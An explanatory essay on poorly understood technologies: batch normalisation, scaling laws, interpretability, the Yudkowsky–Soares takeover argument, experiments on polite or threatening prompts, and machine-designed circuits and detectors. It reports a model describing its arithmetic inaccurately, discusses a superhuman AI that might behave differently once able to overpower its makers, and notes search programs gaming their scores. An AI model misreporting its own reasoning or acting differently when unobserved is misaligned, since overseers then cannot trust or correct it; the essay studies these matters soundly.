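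The second result led to a prediction that engineers could use. A simple image is roughly a mixture of a few basic patterns. According to the proof, noise that adds new patterns should disrupt the network much more than noise that only changes the mixture. Soleymani and colleagues tested this prediction on three collections of images, and it held. The network still read a handwritten 5 correctly after they altered it to look rather like an 8, but it failed when they added a speckle of noise that a person would barely notice. Batch normalisation had by then been in use for about ten years and had done very well in tests, but those tests had not revealed this pattern. Other researchers had noticed that batch normalisation could make networks easier to fool, and the proof partly explains why.

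There is still no settled explanation of how batch normalisation helps training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, describe the main accounts as "largely complementary", and add that its effect on what a network finally learns is less well understood. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) treats a full theory of its stabilising effect as yet to be developed. The 2015 explanation is still taught. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tells students that later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target" and that batch normalisation keeps the target still. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) does better, presenting both explanations and noting that the one based on smoothness is easier to test.

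Although the argument is unsettled, many newer networks save computation by rescaling the values without subtracting the mean. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), subtracting the mean had the unplanned side effect of stopping weights from drifting steadily downwards. In the newer designs they probably drift again, though the paper's title leaves open whether this is harmful. The Navy made a similar change to its juice when it replaced one part of a working remedy without knowing everything that part did.

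### What theorists can explain now

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious answer to Rahimi so far. The fourteen researchers expect a real theory to emerge that resembles the branches of physics that describe motion, and they call it "learning mechanics". Although they advocate this theory, they acknowledge that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error, and that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

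One of their main exhibits is the scaling law. When developers train larger networks of one type, the error on new data falls along a predictable curve:

error = *a* × (computing power)⁻ᵇ

Similar curves hold for the amount of data and the size of the network. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent. A company can measure *a* and *b* on small networks and use them to estimate how well a very expensive one will do before paying for it.

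The alchemy analogy leaves little room for this kind of prediction, even though the prediction came from measurement alone. Nobody knows why the curve has this form or can reliably calculate *b* from the data and the design. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people also found before they could derive them. The Cornish engine tables are also a fair comparison, though the engineers who used them had no formula for predicting how the next engine would perform. A scaling law also predicts only an average error, not which tasks the larger network will be able to do or what it will get wrong.

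Theory has helped more with choosing training settings. The best step size for a small network is usually too large for a wide one, and searching for the right value on a huge network is very expensive. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied what happens as the layers of a network become infinitely wide. They found that most ways of adjusting the settings make training unstable or achieve nothing. Among the rest, only one family lets the network keep learning new internal features. From this they derived rules for scaling each setting with width, which let an engineer find the best step size on a small network and use it on a large one. Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had tuned a network of 6.7 billion weights by experimenting on one of 40 million.

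This is the clearest case in deep learning of theory saving people from blind trials, as Mokyr says theory does. The theory is still incomplete, because it describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the rules work so well at the widths people use.

Theorists have also made progress on gradient descent. In the two-weight valley, a step size of 1 works only if the curvature stays below 2, and in general the limit is 2 divided by the step size. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the steepest curvature during the training of real networks. It rose to this limit and then stayed close to it, so training settled at the edge of instability. Mathematicians can now explain why the curvature stops rising there, and in the simplest form of training they can closely predict the path of the weights. They cannot yet explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks,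 or why the more elaborate methods that companies use to train language models work better than plain gradient descent.

Neural networks may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can record every weight at every step of training and repeat the experiment cheaply. The obstacle is complexity, which physicists handle by predicting temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Simon and colleagues expect the same approach to work for neural networks, and the scaling laws are some evidence that it can. But it would yield a theory of averages, and a hospital may need to know why a network gave one patient a particular answer.

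### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers in interpretability address that need. They take a finished network and try to work out which internal parts produce which behaviour.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, published an unusually detailed attempt to explain how one of its smaller models works. They asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the network they found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas, which the network used to reach the answer, Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they had used it to predict what the replacement would do.

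They also watched the model add 36 and 59. One set of parts estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, so its explanation would have misled a user who relied on it.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left much out. In 2026 Simon and colleagues still called the field "largely a qualitative science". Its researchers rely heavily on human judgement to decide what a pattern stands for, and they have not agreed on a formal definition of an explanation. Some aim to explain whole networks, while others will settle for tools that fix particular problems.

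So far the results resemble what a good naturalist knows about an animal. They are real discoveries that make it hard to claim nobody could ever know how a network works. But they fall far short of what an engineer knows about a bridge, because nobody can yet examine a new network and list the situations in which it will fail.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on alignment

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it the goals its makers intend. Their chapter on alignment, the attempt to give an AI those goals, is titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*.

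The chapter covers how ready AI companies are to solve the alignment problem, how interpretability could help, and whether people could direct an AI to solve it for them. The authors think companies have hopeful ideas where a mature engineering discipline would have calculations. They admire interpretability research, but point out that researchers could see a dangerous goal inside a network without knowing how to remove it. They also think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job.

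Yudkowsky and Soares make a different charge from Rahimi, whose alchemists had a working product. Their alchemists are closer to Dreyfus's, who take small successes as a sign that they will soon make gold. A real alchemist who failed lost a crucible and could try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will get only one attempt with a superhuman AI.

Critics have mostly attacked that last step. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, objected in a 2025 review that the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book does little to support. If AI systems improve gradually, engineers can learn from their mistakes on weak ones, as people have with most technologies. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection. He also thought the book relied too much on comparing AI training with evolution, since developers can test a system in many situations and retrain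 it when they dislike what they see.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system able to overpower its makers. Every earlier test will have involved systems that could not, and a system might behave differently once it can. As with the Navy's limes, the question is how far past test results apply. The critics expect weaker systems to be a fair guide to stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not. A theory of how training produces goals could settle the disagreement, but neither side has such a theory.

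The critics are right that the book does not show that there will be only one attempt. But the history of boiler explosions is a reason not to rely on gradual learning alone when failures are rare and give little warning.

### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. He said the outsiders are right to be alarmed, because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

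Taken literally, the claim that relying on unexplained technology is unprecedented is false. Doctors gave aspirin for more than seventy years before Vane found out how it worked. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive. Farmers who knew nothing about genes bred wheat and dogs into forms that nature had never produced, by keeping the offspring they liked. Breeding is the closest precedent because the breeder, like the person who trains a network, selects for results without designing the mechanism. Amodei has compared making an AI to growing a plant.

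A narrower version of his claim is more convincing. It is hard to find an earlier technology that its makers could inspect so completely but explain so little. The doctor who prescribed aspirin did not understand the human body, but nobody had built the body. The breeder could not see a gene. People write a neural network's training program, choose its data and can read every weight in the trained network, but they still cannot explain how it produces most of its answers.

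## Prompt-writing habits and whether they work

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, responds to a written request called a prompt. It produces its answer a word or so at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. A small change of wording can therefore change the answer, even when a person would think the two versions meant the same thing, and users cannot work out in advance what a change will do.

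People who write prompts have collected formulas. Some say "please", while others threaten the model, offer it a tip, tell it that it is an expert, or ask it to take a deep breath. The deep-breath instruction became known through researchers at Google DeepMind, who in 2023 had a language model repeatedly propose instructions based on how well earlier ones had scored on school maths problems. Of the nine cases, prompt-writing looks most like magic, since a person recites some words and hopes for a result.

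### Why people believe in formulas

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 60 per cent of the time, whatever the tone of the request. People mostly try a trick after a bad answer. If a thousand of them offer the model $200 and ask again, about 600 will get a right answer, and many will credit the offer. The other 400 will have little to report.

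Tests of prompting habits can also measure the wrong thing. The data scientist Max Woolf, writing as minimaxir (2024), pointed out that the viral evidence for tipping was that it made answers longer, and longer answers can easily be worse. He proposed a stricter test, in which the model had to write exactly 200 characters. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Woolf said he had "a strong hunch" that tips work but found it hard to prove.

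The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who did fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, gave the classic account of when people turn to magic. In *Magic, Science and Religion and Other Essays* (1948), he compared two kinds of fishing. Villagers used no magic on the inner lagoon, where poisoning the fish was safe and reliably gave a good catch. Fishing on the open sea was dangerous and the shoals might not appear, so there they performed elaborate rituals. Gardeners likewise relied on their knowledge of soil and seedlings and mended broken fences, but used magic for the weather, pests and luck that no amount of work could control.

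The two kinds of fishing differed in both danger and uncertainty, so comparing them cannot show which one led to the magic. Uncertainty alone may be enough, because prompt-writers have similar habits even though a bad summary puts hardly anyone in danger. People also rarely say "please" to a pocket calculator, whose answers are predictable.

Magic also calms people. Malinowski wrote that its function is to "ritualize man's optimism" (quoted in Today in Science History). Such optimism might help a crew bring a canoe home in a gale, but it doesn't help someone waiting for a chatbot's reply, and it may make them less likely to check the answer.

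Malinowski noticed that nobody could say exactly what would happen to a garden planted without its ritual, because nobody had ever planted one that way. Chatbot users, however, can test a prompt-writing habit by leaving it out.

### "Please" and "I order you"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), a group based at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, compared polite and commanding prompts in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, two popular OpenAI models of the time, on 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are hard enough that people with doctorates in the subject get about 65 per cent right. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". The group asked every question 100 times with each prompt, which produced 19,800 answers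 per prompt from each model.

A model could pass a question by three standards: answering it correctly all 100 times, at least 90 times, or at least 51 times. For GPT-4o, choosing "please" or "I order" made no statistically significant difference to the number of questions passed by any standard. For GPT-4o mini, only one of the three comparisons showed a clear difference, with a pass rate about 7 percentage points higher for "please" by the loosest standard.

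Wording made a large difference on some individual questions, but these differences cancelled out in the average. On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and on another it was right 63 points more often with the other. Picking out the largest of 198 gaps does exaggerate them, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 20 points somewhere in the set, but it would almost never produce one of 60. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why particular wordings helped on particular questions.

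A user who insists that adding "please" to a prompt fixed a problem may be right about that problem. But it would be a mistake to recommend it to other people, because it is about as likely to make their problems worse as better.

Telling the models to format their answers in a set way mattered more on average. Without that instruction, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by nearly 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 12 for GPT-4o mini. Removing it made no clear difference to the share answered correctly at least 51 times out of 100. The instruction seems to have improved the models' consistency but not their knowledge.

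### Rudeness, threats and flattery

*Mind Your Tone* (October 2025), a short paper by Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University, supported the idea that rudeness works. GPT-4o scored 84.8 per cent on 50 questions after insults such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" and 80.8 per cent after very polite requests, a difference equivalent to two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar ran the same questions again for *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the scores were 82.6 and 82.2 per cent.

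They also tried a larger set of 570 questions from 57 subjects, with seven tones and ten runs of each. The new tones included flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." These are the average scores, in per cent, for five of the tones:

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
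| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. They even moved the scores of Google's two similarly named Gemini models in opposite directions, although Flash Lite gave practically identical answers in every run, so its ten runs should be counted as one. Someone who learned to threaten Gemini 2.5 Flash and then switched to a cheaper model could find that threats no longer helped, just as the Navy's protection against scurvy weakened when it replaced lemons with limes.

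*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and also found that the effect of politeness depended on the model and the language. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones, which may be less sensitive. The 50-question test is only weak evidence for this. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 97 per cent in every tone, but the questions were probably just easy, since threats hurt GPT-5-nano's performance more than any other model's on the larger set.

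Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone pushes a model into different modes of reasoning. They propose that a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more, while GPT-5-nano treats it as attempted misuse and devotes its effort to safety checks. They admit that this is speculative. Their main evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40 per cent with tone. Because their explanation allows each model to react differently to the same threat, it could fit almost any results, so it needs a test that it might fail. Until then it resembles alchemy in that it attaches a made-up explanation to a working recipe.

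### Feelings and expert roles

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences in front of questions from six standard tests. Most of these sentences changed accuracy very little, and "I am extremely angry" had little more effect than "I am angry". The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where a speaker's feelings might be relevant.

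In an extra test on school maths problems, the emotional sentence changed scores by less than two points. When the problem was also paraphrased, scores fell by one to eight points. Some of that drop may have come from paraphrases that made the problem less clear, but it suggests that people who want better answers should pay more attention to how they state the problem than to how they address the machine.

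Zhao and colleagues then trained a small neural network to choose an emotion for each question. Its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five tests, and usually better. This is good reason to think that the effects on single questions are partly regular, since a program could not learn to predict pure noise. But nobody can explain why the network picks fear for one question and happiness for another.

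One experiment found a benefit from encouragement. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), people asked ChatGPT to improve an answer, and the answer improved more when they told ChatGPT to take pride in its work. Telling it to feel ashamed worked no better than a neutral request. A rater judged how much the answers had improved, which is a more subjective measure than counting right answers.

Telling a model that it is an expert seems to change the style of its answers more than their accuracy. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions, with and without such a role, and had another language model score the answers out of five. A general expert role raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. Roles slightly improved answers to requests for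 advice but made explanations of concepts worse. People may still believe that the prompt works because the answers sound like an expert's.

Assigning a role can also make results worse. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but that adding irrelevant details about the imaginary expert could lower scores by almost 30 points.

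### Wording that really mattered

Prompt-writing folklore developed around models that were extremely sensitive to wording. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's layout, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift the accuracy of one version of Meta's Llama 2 by as much as 76 points. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, described models as "being cajoled, not programmed" and noted that details could matter a great deal for no obvious reason.

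The most valuable formula from that period was "let's think step by step". In 2022 researchers found that models did better at maths if the prompt ended with it. Unlike most such phrases, it has a sensible explanation. In the text that models learn from, people write words like these before working through a problem, so the phrase leads the model to write out its working. Since each new word depends on the text so far, the model can then use those steps to reach its answer.

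According to *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025), companies then built the habit into training, producing models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 that write out their reasoning without being asked. Mokyr's account would predict this, because people who knew roughly why the recipe worked could do more with it than pass it on.

Models are still sensitive to wording, as the Wharton results on layout and the 2026 results on threats and paraphrases show. But no polite or rude phrase in these tests helped every model, so there is little to justify the lists of magic prompts that people still sell.

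### Is this magic?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Magic?*, the anthropologists Thomas and Veldhuis go further than Clarke's law, arguing that AI shares real features with what anthropologists call magic. They say that magicians manipulate symbols to change the physical world and seek an ideal result without cost or effort. Their examples include the poison oracle of the Zande people of North-Central Africa, who fed poison to a chicken and settled questions of justice by whether it lived. They compare this to the algorithms that now influence judges' sentences.

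The first mark, changing the world with symbols, is too broad, since it also covers a merchant who orders coal by letter. The second, getting a result without effort, fits the prompt folklore very well, because ten words that guarantee a perfect answer would do just that. Thomas and Veldhuis also report an objection from the anthropologist M. C. Elish and the technology researcher danah boyd, who warn that calling AI magic plays down the labour, knowledge and physical resources that go into it. *Context Engineering* (2026), which comes from inside the trade, more bluntly calls prompting a craft wrapped in "romantic mythology" that helps to sell courses.

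A more basic difference between a prompt and a spell is that every word of a prompt enters the calculation that produces the answer, whereas words spoken over a canoe can't affect the tide. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that "please" has some effect, though it takes experiments to find out what that effect is.

Holtzman and Tan argue that it is a mistake to dismiss all prompting as alchemy, because it includes two different activities. Prompt engineers look for whatever wording raises a score and make no claim about why it works. Prompt scientists test claims that could turn out false, such as that a certain phrase improves accuracy on maths tests. Language models are convenient for such tests because researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model as often as they like, which psychologists can't do with a person.

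In *Magic, Science and Religion*, Malinowski (1954) reports a view common among scholars of his time, that observation corrects science but not magic. Prompting is not magic by that standard, since Dobariya and Kumar published a surprising result and then undermined it themselves within months. They did this with the same questions and some computer time, and did not need a theory.

Most users will never run such a test, however, and one person's experience is too small a sample to replace it. When researchers test a formula, their results apply to the models they used and may not hold for the next one.

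## Circuits and detectors designed by machine search

Engineers have used programs to search for hardware designs since at least the 1990s. The engineer specifies what the device should do, and the program tries a huge number of arrangements and keeps those that score best. The result comes without an explanation for the choice and often looks unlike anything a person would draw. Such programs have produced a circuit that distinguishes two tones, radio chips covered in what look like random patches of metal, and plans for gravitational wave detectors. These designs are all opaque, at least at first, but people can check some much more thoroughly than others.

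### Thompson's tone circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a program design a circuit directly on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the chip, whose connections a computer could reset at any time. It had a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, perform a simple logical operation on them and pass on the result. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, where a string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined what each cell did.

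The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz (1,000 cycles a second) from one of 10 kilohertz, producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. A signal crosses a cell in less than five nanoseconds, while the slower tone takes a millisecond per cycle, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not distinguish the tones.

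Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. Starting with 50 random strings, a computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the tones. The program then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining and copying strings, favouring those with high scores, and flipping two or three bits in each. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

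The best of the first fifty circuits put out 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the circuit made no mistakes that Thompson could see.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit used by holding cells at a constant value and checking whether performance suffered. About half the cells had no chain of connections leading to the output, so in theory they could not matter, but some of them did. Holding one of these constant badly degraded the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

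Chip designers take care to avoid such effects. A cell's transistors can produce any voltage within a range, but designers follow rules that give each cell time to settle fully on or off before anything else uses its output. They can then ignore the exact voltages and treat the outputs as ones and zeros. They also divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect each other. Thompson's program had no such rules, so it could use any physical behavior of the silicon.

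The resulting circuit was sensitive to temperature and to the piece of silicon it ran on. During the search, the chip had stayed within five degrees of about 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both times, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. It also did worse on another chip of the same model.

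The circuit still partly worked in its new position, though people sometimes retell the story as if it had stopped working altogether. Another of the final fifty circuits was nearly perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. But Thompson repaired the circuit by running the search again, because he had no way to work out which bits to change. He planned to make future circuits sturdier by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. Those tests would have covered more conditions, but they would not have explained how the circuits worked.

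### How much later analysis explained

Thompson and a colleague later studied the circuit more like neuroscientists than engineers. They probed its internal signals, measured its power use from moment to moment, simulated it, and built a copy from separate chips.

They found that the circuit measures the length of individual pulses. A pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the slow tone and 50 in the fast one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, every part of the circuit settles into a fixed state and stays there until the pulse ends. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output is correct for a pulse of that length. Something on the chip must therefore change during the pulse and record its length, even though the circuit is inactive.

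Thompson and his colleague could explain most of what happens next. One part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the length of the pulse, and two other parts turn the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie beside or on the wires between these parts and slightly alter the delays. But they never found what recorded the length of the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the copy made from separate chips reproduced it. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere on the chip.

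Even this incomplete explanation was useful. Some circuits work for a long time and then suddenly fail, which tests lasting a few seconds would not reveal. Thompson's circuit is unlikely to fail this way because it returns to the same fixed state during every pulse. An engineer could therefore trust it to keep working for months at the right temperature without knowing how it measures time.

### Radio chips made of pixels

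In December 2024 Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, which describes a method for designing radio chips. They worked with frequencies of tens of gigahertz and above, which engineers want for fast wireless links and high-resolution sensing. At these frequencies even a tiny strip of metal on a chip can delay, store or reflect a signal, so the shape of the metal matters a great deal.

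Engineers normally start from a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the Princeton group, describes this as a slow process that relies on trying many settings and on expert experience. In inverse design, the engineer instead specifies the desired performance, and a program searches for a structure that delivers it.

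The engineer first describes the target in terms of how waves should pass through the metal. For a structure with two connections, the main quantity is

transmission = size of the wave leaving connection 2 ÷ size of the wave entering connection 1

The share of the power that gets through is the square of the transmission, so a transmission of 0.9 lets through 81 per cent. A filter might need a transmission near 1 at some frequencies and near 0 at others.

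The program then divides the available area into small squares, or pixels, and treats each one as either metal or bare. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, used the same idea for antennas and noted that it allows almost any shape. A grid of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰.

An electromagnetic simulator can calculate how any of these patterns will behave, but it is too slow for millions of them. The engineers therefore simulate a sample of patterns and train a neural network on the results to predict a pattern's behaviour from its layout. Such a network can be orders of magnitude faster than full simulation, according to *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026). A search program, often a genetic algorithm like Thompson's, can then generate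 patterns and use the network to score them. Karahan and colleagues reported that their method produces designs in minutes.

The network can be wrong, so the engineers check the pattern with the best score in the full simulator. If it passes, they can have the chip made and measure it.

The same group has designed a power amplifier this way, which *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on a related method, lists among earlier work. The amplifier's maximum output stays above half its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz, and it can handle signals in several frequency bands at once, at several gigabits a second. That range includes the 77 gigahertz used by car radar and many of the frequencies meant for fast mobile networks. The result is evidence that these patterns work in metal as well as in a simulator, though it doesn't prove that a person could not have designed something as good.

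### "Humans cannot really understand them"

Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer who led the work, said "Humans cannot really understand them" of these structures, though they can work better than conventional ones. This is too pessimistic in one sense, because the structures are patches of metal on a chip, and physicists have known the equations for electric and magnetic fields since the nineteenth century. Anyone with the layout can calculate how it will behave at an untested frequency, or if the factory makes every edge slightly too wide, which nobody could do for Thompson's circuit.

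Sengupta is right in another sense. A 2022 article on AI and scientific understanding by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. An engineer can do this with an ordinary filter, because she knows that lengthening a certain strip will lower the frequency it blocks. But if the filter is a grid of random-looking pixels, she would have to run the simulator to find out what changing one of them would do.

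Weber did not foresee this gap between calculating and understanding, but it matters less for a radio chip than for a neural network. An engineer can simulate a chip to learn how strongly it will amplify a signal, which is what she needs to know, while a network's calculations don't show whether its answer is right.

Engineers may also be able to choose how hard a chip's design is to understand. *K-TRAIL* lists a 2026 paper by the Princeton group on designing amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". With that control, a company could compare a classical design with a non-intuitive one and decide whether the extra performance justifies using a chip its engineers can't understand.

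### Urania's gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave is a slight stretching and squeezing of space, caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects these waves by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

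*Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) described Urania, a program that searches for better arrangements of a detector's lasers and mirrors. Krenn was at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Germany, and Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari were at LIGO's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology.

There are too many possible layouts to try one by one. One laser, two light sensors and four mirrors or beam splitters, which divide a beam in two, can be arranged in about 3,000 ways. With ten mirrors or beam splitters, there are more than 100 million layouts, and each has its own distances and mirror strengths to adjust. Krenn and his colleagues therefore created a general template, a grid of cells in which four mirrors surround a device that splits or redirects light. Setting a mirror to let all the light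 through has the same effect as removing it, so Urania can turn one layout into another by adjusting the grid's settings gradually. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

Urania improves each layout with a form of gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It ran a thousand of these searches in parallel, usually starting from the better designs it already had, and removed parts that made no difference. The whole project took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

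The scores came from a simulator. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which describes a more recent system for the same kind of search, gives a formula that amounts to

noise relative to signal = √(quantum noise² + laser intensity noise² + laser frequency noise²) ÷ response to the wave

A good detector has a low value across the frequencies that astronomers care about. Quantum noise comes from the randomness of light, and the other two terms come from imperfections in the laser.

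Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each purpose, so that Urania's designs could not outperform it merely by using better settings for a familiar layout. They published 50 designs that outperformed the tuned Voyager.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* came out in *Physical Review X* in April 2025. The abstract of its final version says the designs could increase the observable volume of the universe by up to 50-fold. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so this means detecting sources about 3.7 times as far away. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's group, attributes the 50-fold figure to a detector specialised for the signal that follows the merger of two neutron stars. The page gives a two- to five-fold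 gain for an all-purpose detector.

Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a more modest estimate, saying that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if physicists had known these ideas when they built it. By the cube rule, that is roughly a third to a half more volume. All these figures come from calculation, and nobody has built any of the 50 detectors.

### How physicists worked out one of the designs

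Adhikari said that Urania's first designs were a mess, without symmetry or beauty, and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had proposed them. The team simplified the best ones but still needed months to understand how they worked. The all-purpose detector is the most useful example to examine, because its main technique turned out to be an old idea.

The idea is a way of cancelling part of the quantum noise. The number of photons that hit a mirror varies at random from moment to moment, so the light pushes the mirror about. When the mirror moves, it changes how far the light travels, and therefore the timing of the light waves, which physicists call phase. A gravitational wave also changes the phase. A sensor that measures only phase therefore gets

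phase reading = signal + phase noise − *K* × intensity noise

where *K* measures how strongly the light disturbs the mirrors and is largest at low frequencies. A more powerful laser makes the phase noise smaller relative to the signal, but it also increases *K*.

The outgoing light still carries the random variations in intensity that pushed the mirrors. Suppose the sensor measures a mixture of the two properties, the phase plus *K* times the intensity. The unwanted term then cancels:

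phase + *K* × intensity = signal + phase noise

Because *K* changes with frequency, the mixture must too. A long space between mirrors, called a filter cavity, can do this by shifting light of different frequencies by different amounts. Physicists call the method variational readout. According to Quanta Magazine, Russian physicists had identified the principles decades earlier, but nobody had pursued them experimentally.

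Urania's detector has a three-kilometre filter cavity between the arms and the sensor. To check whether the cavity was performing variational readout, Krenn and colleagues simulated variations in intensity and found that hardly any of them showed up in the reading at any frequency. The quantum noise also no longer grew without limit at low frequencies. Variational readout should produce both results.

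Unlike in the original method, a little light from the filter cavity goes back into the main instrument, where its pressure acts on the mirrors like a weak spring. With this return path, the detector was 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 hertz as in a simulation with the cavity sealed. The physicists had changed one thing at a time, as Homberg did with his mortars, but they also knew from theory what to look for.

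They explained two more designs in some detail. A supernova detector uses mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which light can easily push. This amplifies the signal about a thousand times and the noise only a little, and they described it as a new generalisation of a known technique. They found the design for neutron-star mergers the least intuitive of the three. To simplify it, they accepted half the sensitivity. By the cube rule, that leaves only about an eighth of the volume, so most of the gain in the headline figure depends on parts the simpler version omits.

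### Effects missing from the simulator

Thompson's program tested circuits on a real chip, so it could use any effect the chip produced, including some that nobody had thought of. Urania and the Princeton program use a model to calculate how a design would behave, so their designs can rely only on effects in the model or on mistakes in it. This makes the designs easier to analyse, but something the model leaves out could stop a design from working when built.

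Krenn and colleagues measured each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, Urania often chose useless detectors that were extremely sensitive in very narrow bands exactly at the test frequencies. Thompson had met the same problem when circuits that simply connected the input to the output earned points through a quirk in his measurements. The search got stuck on them until he adjusted the scoring.

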